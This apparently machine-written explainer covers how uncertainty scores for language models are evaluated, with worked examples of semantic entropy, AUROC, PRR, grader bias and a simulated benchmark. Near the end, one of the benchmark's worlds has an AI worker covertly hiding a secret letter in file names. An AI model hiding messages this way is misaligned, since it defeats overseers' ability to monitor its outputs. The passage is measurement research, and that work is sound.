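# Evaluations that separate lack of knowledge, confusion about the task and confident error in AI models

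## Three reasons for a wrong answer, and how uncertainty is measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. It will answer almost any question, including questions it has no means of answering correctly. Researchers therefore attach an uncertainty score to the answer, which is any number that represents how unsure the model is. Software can use the score to withhold a doubtful answer, look something up, or ask the user what they meant. The right response depends on why the answer would be wrong, but most evaluations of uncertainty scores record only whether it was wrong.

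The question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), shows the difference. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 animated film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose a user has the 1967 film in mind and asks a model the question ten times. The runs below are invented, but the actors are real.

In the first case, the user names the 1967 film, but the model doesn't know who voiced the snake. Its answers vary among actors its training linked to the film: sometimes Holloway, and otherwise George Sanders, Sebastian Cabot or Phil Harris, who voiced other animals in it. In the second, the user forgets to name the film, and the model mostly answers Johansson, from the 2016 version. That is correct for the question as worded but useless to this user, who meant the 1967 film. In the third, the user names both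 the film and the snake, but the model answers a different question correctly by naming Bruce Reitherman, who voiced the boy Mowgli. In the last, the model answers Mel Blanc, who had no part in the film, ten times out of ten.

The scattered names come from lack of knowledge. Johansson and Reitherman both come from confusion about the task, which means the model has not settled what the user is asking. This happens either because the question is too unclear for anyone to answer without clarification or because the model misreads a clear one. Blanc is a confident error, a wrong answer given with a low uncertainty score or no expressed doubt. These categories can overlap, since a model that answers Reitherman ten times out of ten also gets a low uncertainty score. In both cases the outputs show one wrong name repeated, so an observer needs another test, such as asking who voiced Mowgli, to tell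 them apart.

Answers can also vary without any error, because a clear question can have several correct answers. A model asked to name any one actor from the 1967 cast could correctly answer Holloway, Sanders, Cabot or Harris.

### Epistemic, aleatoric and recoverable uncertainty

Machine learning researchers have long divided a model's uncertainty into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain for a perfect predictor given the same input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone might put 50% on the coin landing heads and 50% on "kichwa" meaning "head" rather than "tail". A dictionary would settle what the word means, but no ordinary source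 of information would settle the toss.

By these definitions, not knowing the voice actor is epistemic uncertainty. The unclear question creates aleatoric uncertainty, because a predictor that knew every cast list would still have to divide its probability between Holloway and Johansson if it were given only the words "the snake in The Jungle Book". Much of the literature classifies ambiguity this way. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses ambiguous inputs as a standard example of irreducible uncertainty, and *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also uses the word "irreducible".

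Yet the user can remove all of this uncertainty by typing "1967". The same tension appears within individual papers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible variability in the task, gives "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example, and then recommends asking the user for clarification. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates clarifications to minimise aleatoric uncertainty.

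The phrase "given the same input" resolves the difficulty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting. In their example, two classes of object overlap when the learner measures a single feature, so even the best predictor must guess in the overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes. The coin toss can change category too, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, because anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict its fall better than chance. Typing "1967" works like adding the second feature, because it changes the input.

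The theory is consistent only while the input stays fixed, and in a conversation the input changes. For this reason, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the two-way division is too limited for models that talk with users, and they propose a separate category for what the user has left unspecified. A broader term, recoverable uncertainty, covers any uncertainty that an available step, such as supplying a fact or clarifying the question, would remove. The missing fact and the missing film title are both recoverable, though by different steps, while the variety in the cast question needs no such step.

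The misreading also fits poorly into the old division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When a question is clear and has one answer, a perfect predictor would have no uncertainty about it. The aleatoric part is therefore zero and the whole failure counts as epistemic, even if the model can produce Holloway's name when the question is worded slightly differently. Epistemic uncertainty thus covers missing facts, misread questions and false "facts" learned in training. Aleatoric uncertainty includes both unclear questions and questions with several valid answers. Even a score that separated the two kinds perfectly would not identify the cause of an error.

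### Five kinds of uncertainty score

*Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing uncertainty scores for language models into four families, by whether they use token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement among samples or internal states. A fifth, older approach is to compare several models.

The model already computes token probabilities when it generates an answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 and ten give 0.35, so a long answer looks uncertain just because it is long. The usual correction, length normalisation, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which brings both answers back to 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it because it works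 reasonably well, though they concede that it has little theoretical justification. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, observe a further problem, which is that a model may divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Each sentence then has a low probability, even though the model is not uncertain about the capital.

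Their remedy, semantic entropy, belongs to the scores that measure agreement among samples. It is the spread of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. The procedure first samples several answers to one question. A second language model then checks pairs of answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Adding up the probabilities within each group c gives p(c), and the score is the entropy of the groups:

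SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with the question "What is the capital of France?". If a model gives Paris probability 0.5, Rome 0.4 and London 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with the same probabilities, ordinary entropy is still 0.94. Semantic entropy falls to 0.33, because the first two answers mean the same thing and are grouped together with a probability of 0.9.

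When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of samples in each group as p(c). Their main experiments use ten samples per question. If ten answers split 4, 3, 2 and 1 over four names, the sum is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28. It can range from 0, when all ten answers agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ. The Jungle Book runs, with illustrative counts, give the following results.

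| Run | Ten sampled answers | Correct for this user | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Holloway 4, Sanders 3, Cabot 2, Harris 1 | 4 | 1.28 |
| Film left out of the question | Johansson 8, Holloway 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Clear question misread | Reitherman 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Same false answer every time | Blanc 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Any cast member will do | Holloway 4, Sanders 3, Cabot 2, Harris 1 | 10 | 1.28 |

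The zeros fit what Farquhar and colleagues claim for semantic entropy. They offer it as a detector of what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and they explicitly leave out errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. The two values of 1.28 are a bigger problem, because the samples are identical and only the question differs. An unclear question also does not always score 0.50. Tang and colleagues stress that a model may know only one of the two films, and such a model would answer Johansson ten times and score zero, though the question is just as unclear. The grouping step can also cause false alarms, as in one example from Farquhar and colleagues where it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups.

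Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy captures. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors it detects to a lack of knowledge, although their analysis does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as another name for "aleatoric semantic uncertainty".

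Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, as a percentage or in words. Words must then be converted into numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles the values that people attach to 115 such phrases, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99, and finds that models use the phrases at substantially different levels. It therefore fits a new scale to each model, using answers already marked right or wrong. In a related method, P(True), the model is shown a list of its own sampled answers and asked whether a particular one is true. The probability it assigns to the reply "True" is taken as its confidence.

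Measuring disagreement between models requires an ensemble, which is a set of models trained separately on the same task. The disagreement score, the traditional estimate of epistemic uncertainty, is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. Suppose two models each put 50% on Holloway and 50% on Sanders. The averaged prediction is also 50/50, so its entropy and each model's own entropy are all 0.69, and the score is zero. If one model is certain of Holloway and the other of Sanders, the average is still 50/50, but the individual entropies are zero, so the score is 0.69. This method is rarely practical for large language models because, as Kuhn and colleagues note, training several of them is often too expensive. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* applies the same calculation to a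 single model's answers to several clarified versions of the question, and counts disagreement between the versions as aleatoric uncertainty.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal states whether the model's answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues train one by fitting a logistic regression to the values in the model's final hidden layer, using answers marked right or wrong. The probe performs worse when new questions come from a different dataset. Because the labels only mark answers as right or wrong, they don't train the probe to distinguish a missing fact from a misread question.

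### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers mostly test such scores with two measures. One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measures departures from this with the expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin are averaged, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model answers 50 questions at confidence 0.9 and gets 35 right, and another 50 at 0.6 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

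A well-calibrated score can still be useless. The same model has 65 correct answers out of 100, so if it gave all 100 answers a score of 0.65, its calibration error would be zero, but the score would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also requires a score that can be interpreted as a probability, which an entropy of 1.28 cannot be.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the answers. It is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. If two wrong answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.3, and three correct ones have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy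 had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

AUROC depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose every correct answer is identical across ten samples and so has an uncertainty score of zero. A wrong answer from missing knowledge, with a score of 1.28, ranks above every correct answer. A false answer repeated all ten times also scores zero, so it ties with the correct answers, and each tie counts as half. If missing knowledge accounts for 80% of the wrong answers and repeated falsehoods for the rest, AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. If the proportions are reversed, it is 0.60. The scoring method is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell which kind of error it detects from an AUROC published without the mix of errors.

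There are three views on what an evaluator must know about each test item before validating an uncertainty score on it. The first is that knowing whether the model's answer was correct is enough, provided the test is large and varied. The second is that the evaluator needs the reference distribution, the true probabilities of the possible answers, because without it the evaluator can't tell how much uncertainty a perfect predictor would have left. The third is that the evaluator needs to know the cause of each failure, which can be found by seeing what change corrects the answer.

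## The view that predicting correctness is test enough

Someone who asks a model a question mainly needs to know whether to rely on the answer. If half of the answers with a given uncertainty score are wrong, that person should check all of them, whatever caused the errors. On this view, a score passes if it separates right answers from wrong ones over a large and varied set of questions. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, argue on practical grounds that any number can serve as a measure of uncertainty if it reflects the relevant properties and helps with reliability tasks, such as passing doubtful outputs to a human.

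### Chow's rule

The view also has decision theory behind it. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out the rule in a general form, and the simplest case takes a few lines. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the answer to question x has probability p(x) of being correct, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p(x). The decision on one question doesn't change the cost of any other, so the total cost is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option each time:

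answer if 1 − p(x) < c; abstain if 1 − p(x) > c

If some errors are worse than others, the expected loss r(x) = Σ p(y|x) ℓ(y, h(x)) replaces 1 − p(x). Here h(x) is the system's answer, y ranges over the possible true answers, and ℓ(y, h(x)) is the loss from answering h(x) when y is true.

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this threshold to show that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is high enough, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

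Often nobody can say what loss to assign to abstaining. Franc and colleagues prove that a rule of the same form is still optimal if the operator instead sets a maximum error rate for the answered questions, or a minimum share of questions to answer. Only the threshold and the treatment of questions exactly at the threshold change. In every version, the system needs only a score that ranks questions by expected loss, which they call a proper uncertainty score.

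The derivation of the rule doesn't depend on where the loss comes from. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of naming the wrong voice actor because it barely knows the cast of The Jungle Book. It has the same chance of giving another user the wrong answer because that user forgot to say which film they meant. With c at 0.2, the model should abstain in both cases. The rule counts all of the expected loss, including the part that even the best possible predictor would incur. Regret, a rival measure, subtracts that part.

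Some systems already use scores in this way. *ReDAct* (2026) applies them to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The system passes a decision from a small, cheap model to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty is high. It doesn't need to identify why the small model is uncertain, but the handover will only help if the larger model can do better with the same input.

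### From marked answers to a number

LM-Polygraph, the software behind the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, shows how the standard test works. It covers nearly thirty scoring methods and eleven tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. A model produces an output for every item in a dataset. A grader compares each output with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong, or gives it a quality grade. Each method assigns uncertainty scores without using the grader's marks, and the evaluator measures how well the scores predict them.

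AUROC is one such measure. Another is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) used to test whether scores could pick out sentences that are hard to translate or transcribe. The evaluator discards the most uncertain answers one by one and records the average quality of those that remain. A is the area under the resulting curve, and the ratio compares it with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

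PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A value of 1 means that the score ranks answers in the best possible order for discarding, and 0 means that the order is no better than chance. A negative value means that good answers tend to be discarded first.

In an invented example, a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. Ordered from least to most uncertain, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. A perfect uncertainty score would rank the four wrong answers as the most uncertain.

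| Answers discarded | Share correct among the rest | Share correct with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.811 | 0.887 |

The calculation uses the averages in place of the areas. Random rejection leaves the expected share at 0.6 throughout, so PRR is (0.811 − 0.6) / (0.887 − 0.6) = 0.74. AUROC for the same answers is 0.83, because the wrong answer has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs.

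Unlike AUROC, PRR accepts graded quality as well as right-or-wrong marks, so it also suits translations and summaries. But the score depends on where the evaluator stops discarding outputs. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%, on the grounds that few real applications could reject more than half of their outputs. With that limit, the ten answers above give a PRR of 0.60 instead of 0.74. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) continues to 100% and assigns a quality of 1 to the empty set that remains. Published PRR values are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same conventions.

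### Two scores with the same AUROC

The main objection is that pooling results from different kinds of question can hide what a score detects. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of a test's 100 clear questions and 20 of its 100 unclear ones. Score A is low on every clear question and high on every unclear one. It contains no information about whether the model knows any particular answer.

Its AUROC is the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct answer in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The 100 wrong and 100 correct answers form 10,000 pairs. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the wrong answer comes from an unclear question and the correct one from a clear question, so the wrong answer has the higher score. In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, the reverse is true. The remaining 3,200 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. Among clear questions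 alone, or unclear questions alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50.

By comparison, score B is high for 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, whether or not the question is clear.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores among 80 correct answers to clear questions | 0 | 16 |
| High scores among 20 wrong answers to clear questions | 0 | 16 |
| High scores among 20 correct answers to unclear questions | 20 | 4 |
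| High scores among 80 wrong answers to unclear questions | 80 | 64 |
| AUROC, all questions | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, clear questions only | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, unclear questions only | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Each score is high for 100 answers, and 80 of those are wrong, so any measure that uses only the scores and the right-or-wrong marks will give A and B the same result. A larger test with the same proportions wouldn't separate them either.

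A defender of the view can reply that score A is still useful for deciding when to abstain. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of 0.3, answering all 200 questions gives a total penalty of 100. Abstaining on the 100 questions with high scores reduces the total to 50, with 30 from the abstentions and 20 from the remaining errors. Score B also halves the penalty, so a user who can only accept or ignore an answer has no reason to prefer either score.

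The two scores stop being equally useful when the system can do something other than abstain. Suppose it can search for missing facts, and searching would correct all 20 wrong answers to clear questions. If it searches whenever the score is high, it corrects 16 of them with score B. It corrects none with score A, because it searches only on unclear questions, and a cast list can't reveal which film the user meant. If the system instead asks the user for clarification, score A works better. The system then asks about all 80 unclear questions it would have answered wrongly, and about no clear ones. With score B, it misses 16 of those 80 and needlessly asks 32 users to clarify.

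Chow's derivation gives the same result when it is extended to more options. In the original, the only alternative to answering is abstaining, which carries a penalty c whatever the reason for the doubt. The expected loss from searching is the penalty for the search plus the chance that the answer is still wrong afterwards, and this chance depends on why the original answer was wrong. A system that must choose between answering, looking something up and asking the user therefore needs more than the probability of an error.

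The mix of questions also matters for the abstaining user. If the designers of a film app add a box for the year of release, the unclear questions disappear. Score A's AUROC then falls to 0.50 while score B's stays at 0.80. The pooled test would not have predicted this difference.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how much the mix matters for real methods. They took questions with several correct answers and had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways, with human checks. One version has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one omits a detail needed to answer it. This produced 539 questions of each kind. They then ran 16 scoring methods on five models and calculated PRR over the first 75% of rejections.

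All 16 methods did worse once the test included other kinds of question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.425 on all three kinds together. Stated confidence fell from second of the 16 on single-answer questions, with 0.611, to second from last on the full mix, with 0.319. An evaluator looking for the best method for abstaining would choose differently depending on the test set. So even if predicting correctness is test enough, the test set must match what users ask. Tests made only of clear questions with one answer avoid the problem of mixing kinds of question, and proofs that entropy tracks ignorance apply to them.

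In this experiment, when a question was unclear, the grader counted a request for clarification as correct and any specific answer as wrong. A grader with only a reference answer couldn't have done this, because someone first had to establish that the question was unclear. The correctness label therefore already included some information about the cause of an error.

### Errors in the marking

Even when the questions are clear, this view depends on accurate marking. Human marking is slow, so most evaluations use automatic graders. ROUGE-L, a common choice, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Its F1 version divides twice the number of words in that sequence by the combined length of the two texts. If the reference is "Sterling Holloway", the answer "Sterling Holloway" scores 1, but "Sterling Holloway voiced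 the snake in the 1967 film" scores 4/11 = 0.36. With the often-used pass mark of 0.5, the grader marks the full sentence wrong.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* why this distorts comparisons between uncertainty scores. A score based on the probability of the whole answer also penalises length. The long sentence about Holloway is therefore both scored as uncertain and marked wrong, so the score appears to have detected an error where there was none.

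Random marking errors would do less harm. If the grader flips each mark with probability p, and right and wrong answers are equally common, the measured AUROC is the true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p, according to a derivation in Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. With one mark in ten flipped, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but their order is unchanged. Santilli and colleagues prove that the order is no longer guaranteed when the marking errors correlate with the uncertainty scores, because the errors then raise or lower each method's AUROC by a different amount.

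They checked the effect with eight scoring methods, four models, four question-answering datasets and seven graders. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. As a control, they treated answer length as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive under graders that compare words or numerical representations of the text, but came last when another language model judged the answers. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them best. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, provided they are checked against human marks before being used on a new task. They warn that using the same model to judge the answers and to help produce the uncertainty scores could bring the correlation back.

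Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far a researcher could exploit the choice of grader. For each of 14 methods, they picked the grader that gave it the best results and counted how often the method reached the top three. They compared this with how often it did so under an average of several language-model judges.

| Method | Top-three share, averaged judges | Top-three share, most favourable grader |
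|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity (a length-normalised probability) | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |

Thirteen of the 14 gained from the choice. Some of the disagreement between graders arises because the widely used implementation of BLEU, another word-matching grader, returns zero whenever either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so BLEU would mark "Sterling Holloway" wrong even against an identical reference.

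In the last row of the table, answer length still reached the top three more often than the basic form of semantic entropy under the averaged judges, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that answer length came last under their judge. The two teams used different models and mostly different datasets, and Santilli and colleagues told their models to answer in one brief sentence. Length may help predict errors in one setting and not in another, so using a better judge isn't enough to determine how much credit a length-sensitive score deserves.

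Single judges are also noisy. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of a method's measured performance can reach 0.04 with one judge, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08, as large as many of the gaps between methods. To reduce this noise, they calculate AUROC separately under several combinations of judge and prompt, then average the results. Four judges roughly halve the standard deviation, and using more than ten adds little. The judging for all their experiments cost about $40, so using several judges is affordable.

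They also recommend tasks that need no judge, such as programming problems with automatic tests, and they combine the results using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each pairing of a model and a dataset counts as a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. No method was best on every type of task. These changes make the grading of answers more reliable, but scores A and B above were indistinguishable even with perfect grading.

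### Are the scores only clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. Unsupervised clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity, without information about the correct groups. They argue that the main scoring methods do only this, so the scores measure how consistent a model's outputs are and can't reveal whether the outputs are true. They add that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so the field has no ground truth for validating its scores.

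Chen and colleagues make the argument separately for each type of method. Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers by meaning. Graph-based methods calculate how similar each pair of sampled answers is and use all the similarities to estimate the number of distinct meanings. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, supposedly tests whether the answer lies in a high-confidence region of the model's internal states. Chen and colleagues do not apply the argument to token-level entropy, ensembles or classifiers trained on correctness labels.

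The description is accurate for semantic entropy, whose inventors already accept that it misses repeated falsehoods. The evidence that it fits P(True) is thin, consisting of a plot of one model's internal states on one dataset, in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate groups. But a model computes the probability of "True" from those same internal states, so we should expect some separation however the model reaches its judgement. A classifier trained on correctness labels could produce a similar plot, and Chen and colleagues don't count such classifiers as clustering.

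Another result from Chen and colleagues is in tension with their claim that the methods are "philosophically identical". They took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, then divided the number that two methods shared by the number that either had selected. The result was 0.134 for semantic entropy and a graph-based method, and 0.080 for semantic entropy and P(True). Two random selections of that size would give about 0.05. They reasonably present the low overlap as a sign that the methods lack a common standard, but it also suggests that the methods do not all measure the same consistency.

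The claim about ground truth combines two problems. The first is that correctness is hard to establish for open-ended text, as the work on graders confirms. But Chen and colleagues themselves propose testing every method first on programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer is correct, and on mathematics problems with fixed answers. Correctness labels in those areas are about as objective as labels can be. The second problem is that the score is computed by clustering, but it can still be tested against those labels, just as researchers can compare the output of any clustering algorithm with known categories.

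A correctness label also doesn't show how uncertain the model should have been about a given question, but Chow's rule doesn't require this information. An evaluator can check a stated confidence of 80% against many answers, even though no single answer could confirm it. The right level of uncertainty for a single question matters only to someone who wants to know how much of the remaining 20% chance of error a perfect predictor could have avoided.

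Chen and colleagues are most persuasive about averages. They point out that a method can have an AUROC of 0.80 and still assign high confidence to a dangerous error, because the easy cases outweigh that error in the average. They propose setting the rate of false alarms below 0.1% of correct answers and reporting the share of errors that the score still catches. They would also report AUROC across a range of settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. When the temperature is near zero, all the samples agree, so any score based on disagreement does no better than guessing.

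The false-alarm test is stricter than AUROC, but it might not reveal confident errors. In the earlier example, where missing knowledge caused 80% of the errors and repeated falsehoods caused the rest, semantic entropy would catch 80% of the errors with no false alarms. The evaluator would see a good score, but wouldn't know that the method had missed every repeated falsehood unless they had labelled those errors separately.

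In a reply to their critics, Chen and colleagues say that a score's practical value depends on whether it distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones. Vashurin and colleagues apply the same standard, with stricter thresholds and better labels. Automatic tests for code supply the best labels, but a program can fail them because the model doesn't know a library function or because it misread the specification, and both failures are labeled "wrong".

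## The view that the true answer probabilities must be known

Suppose a model reads X-rays and reports a 50% chance that an injured bone will need a cast. The scans with this prediction may be ambiguous, so that even the best doctor would put the chance at 50% for each one. Or every scan may be clear to a good doctor, with half the bones needing a cast, but the model can't tell which half. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* to explain why one outcome per scan isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. In both cases, the evaluator finds that half the patients needed a cast, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.50 because every scan gets the same score.

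A larger test doesn't reveal the difference if each scan still comes with only one outcome. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to train a better model, because a better model could get all the clear scans right but would gain nothing on the ambiguous ones. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 result by Barber showing that the problem is general. With one answer per input, nobody can tell how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones without making assumptions about the true ones. On the second view, an evaluator therefore needs to know the true answer probabilities for each test item.

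### Splitting the loss

Log loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the true probabilities are p(y) and the model reports q(y), its expected log loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(y) ln q(y). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits it into two terms:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

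The first term on the right is the entropy of the reference distribution. Even a predictor that reports the true probabilities has this much expected loss, so the term measures the uncertainty in the outcome itself. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model reports the true probabilities and positive otherwise. It is the regret for log loss, meaning the expected loss that the model would avoid by reporting the true probabilities. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) extends this reasoning to every loss whose expected value only the true probabilities minimise, and measures epistemic uncertainty as the excess over that minimum.

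Suppose a paper submitted to a conference has a true acceptance probability of 0.86, and a model reports 0.70. The losses below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| | Model reports 0.70 | Model reports 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the paper is accepted (86% chance) | 0.357 | 0.151 |
| Loss if the paper is rejected (14% chance) | 1.204 | 1.966 |
| Expected loss | 0.475 | 0.405 |

Of the expected loss of 0.475, then, 0.405 is entropy and 0.070 is divergence.

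An evaluator who sees only the committee's decision can't calculate this split. If the committee rejects the paper, the forecast of 0.70 has a lower loss than the true probability. The evaluator would need about 90 papers like this one for the true probability's average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Even an average loss measured precisely at 0.475 would be hard to interpret, because a perfect forecaster would have the same expected loss on papers with an acceptance probability of 0.82.

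With the reference distribution, the evaluator can calculate both terms for every item and check whether an uncertainty score rises with the divergence, as a measure of ignorance should, or with the entropy.

### ProbabilityBench

The paper with an acceptance probability of 0.86 comes from a simulation in *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which obtains exact probabilities by inventing the world its questions are about. In its peer-review world, each paper has eight qualities, such as novelty, technical validity and clarity, and each quality has a level of 0, 1 or 2. A paper's score is a weighted sum of these levels, with small bonuses for certain combinations. To represent differences between committees, the simulator adds a random whole number from −5 to 5, which is zero 72% of the time. These numbers fully determine the outcome, because the committee accepts the paper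 if the total is at least 11.5, unless the paper has a serious technical flaw.

The model being tested sees only a short memo, which describes some or all of the qualities, along with irrelevant details such as the number of figures, but never the random adjustment. To find the true probability, Dai and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that would produce the same memo, then calculate what share of this total leads to acceptance.

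The memo for the paper above describes a theoretical work with a sound argument, strong evidence and clear writing, but little novelty and a narrow topic. Validity adds 4.0 to the score, evidence 3.6, clarity 2.2, and three middling qualities a combined 2.2. The total is 12.0, so the committee accepts the paper unless the adjustment is −1 or lower, which happens 14% of the time. The probability of acceptance is therefore 0.86. If the memo left out the paper's novelty, the reader would have to allow for higher levels of it, and the probability under the same rules would be 0.93. The "true" probability thus depends on what the memo discloses, just as aleatoric uncertainty depends on the input.

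Turning a case into prose could change its probability. If the writer used more negative words for papers that the committee went on to reject, the memo would leak the outcome. If the writer used one phrase for both substantial and major novelty, the memo would lose information. Dai and colleagues prove that the probability stays the same if the text depends on nothing about the case except the disclosed attributes and a reader can recover all of those attributes from the text. They meet both conditions by using templates with a fixed phrase for each category and a program that reads the attributes back. Memos written freely by a language model would be more natural, but they would have to be shown to meet the same conditions.

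There are three such worlds, each with three settings that hide progressively more. The last column gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve from the memo.

| World | Question | Bayes error, from least to most hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Will the committee accept the paper? | 3.4%, 9.1%, 10.9% |
| Covert transfer | Did an AI worker hide a secret letter in a file name? | 1.9%, 7.4%, 14.5% |
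| Credit risk | Will the company default within a year? | 2.6%, 10.8%, 16.7% |

In the covert-transfer world, the worker hides the secret letter in the file name half the time, at a position that depends on the type of report. The memo doesn't give this rule, so a model has to infer it from examples. If the memo narrows the secret letter to m possibilities and the letter at the right position is one of them, the probability that the worker hid it there, rather than the match being due to chance, is 26/(26 + m), or 0.76 when m is 8.

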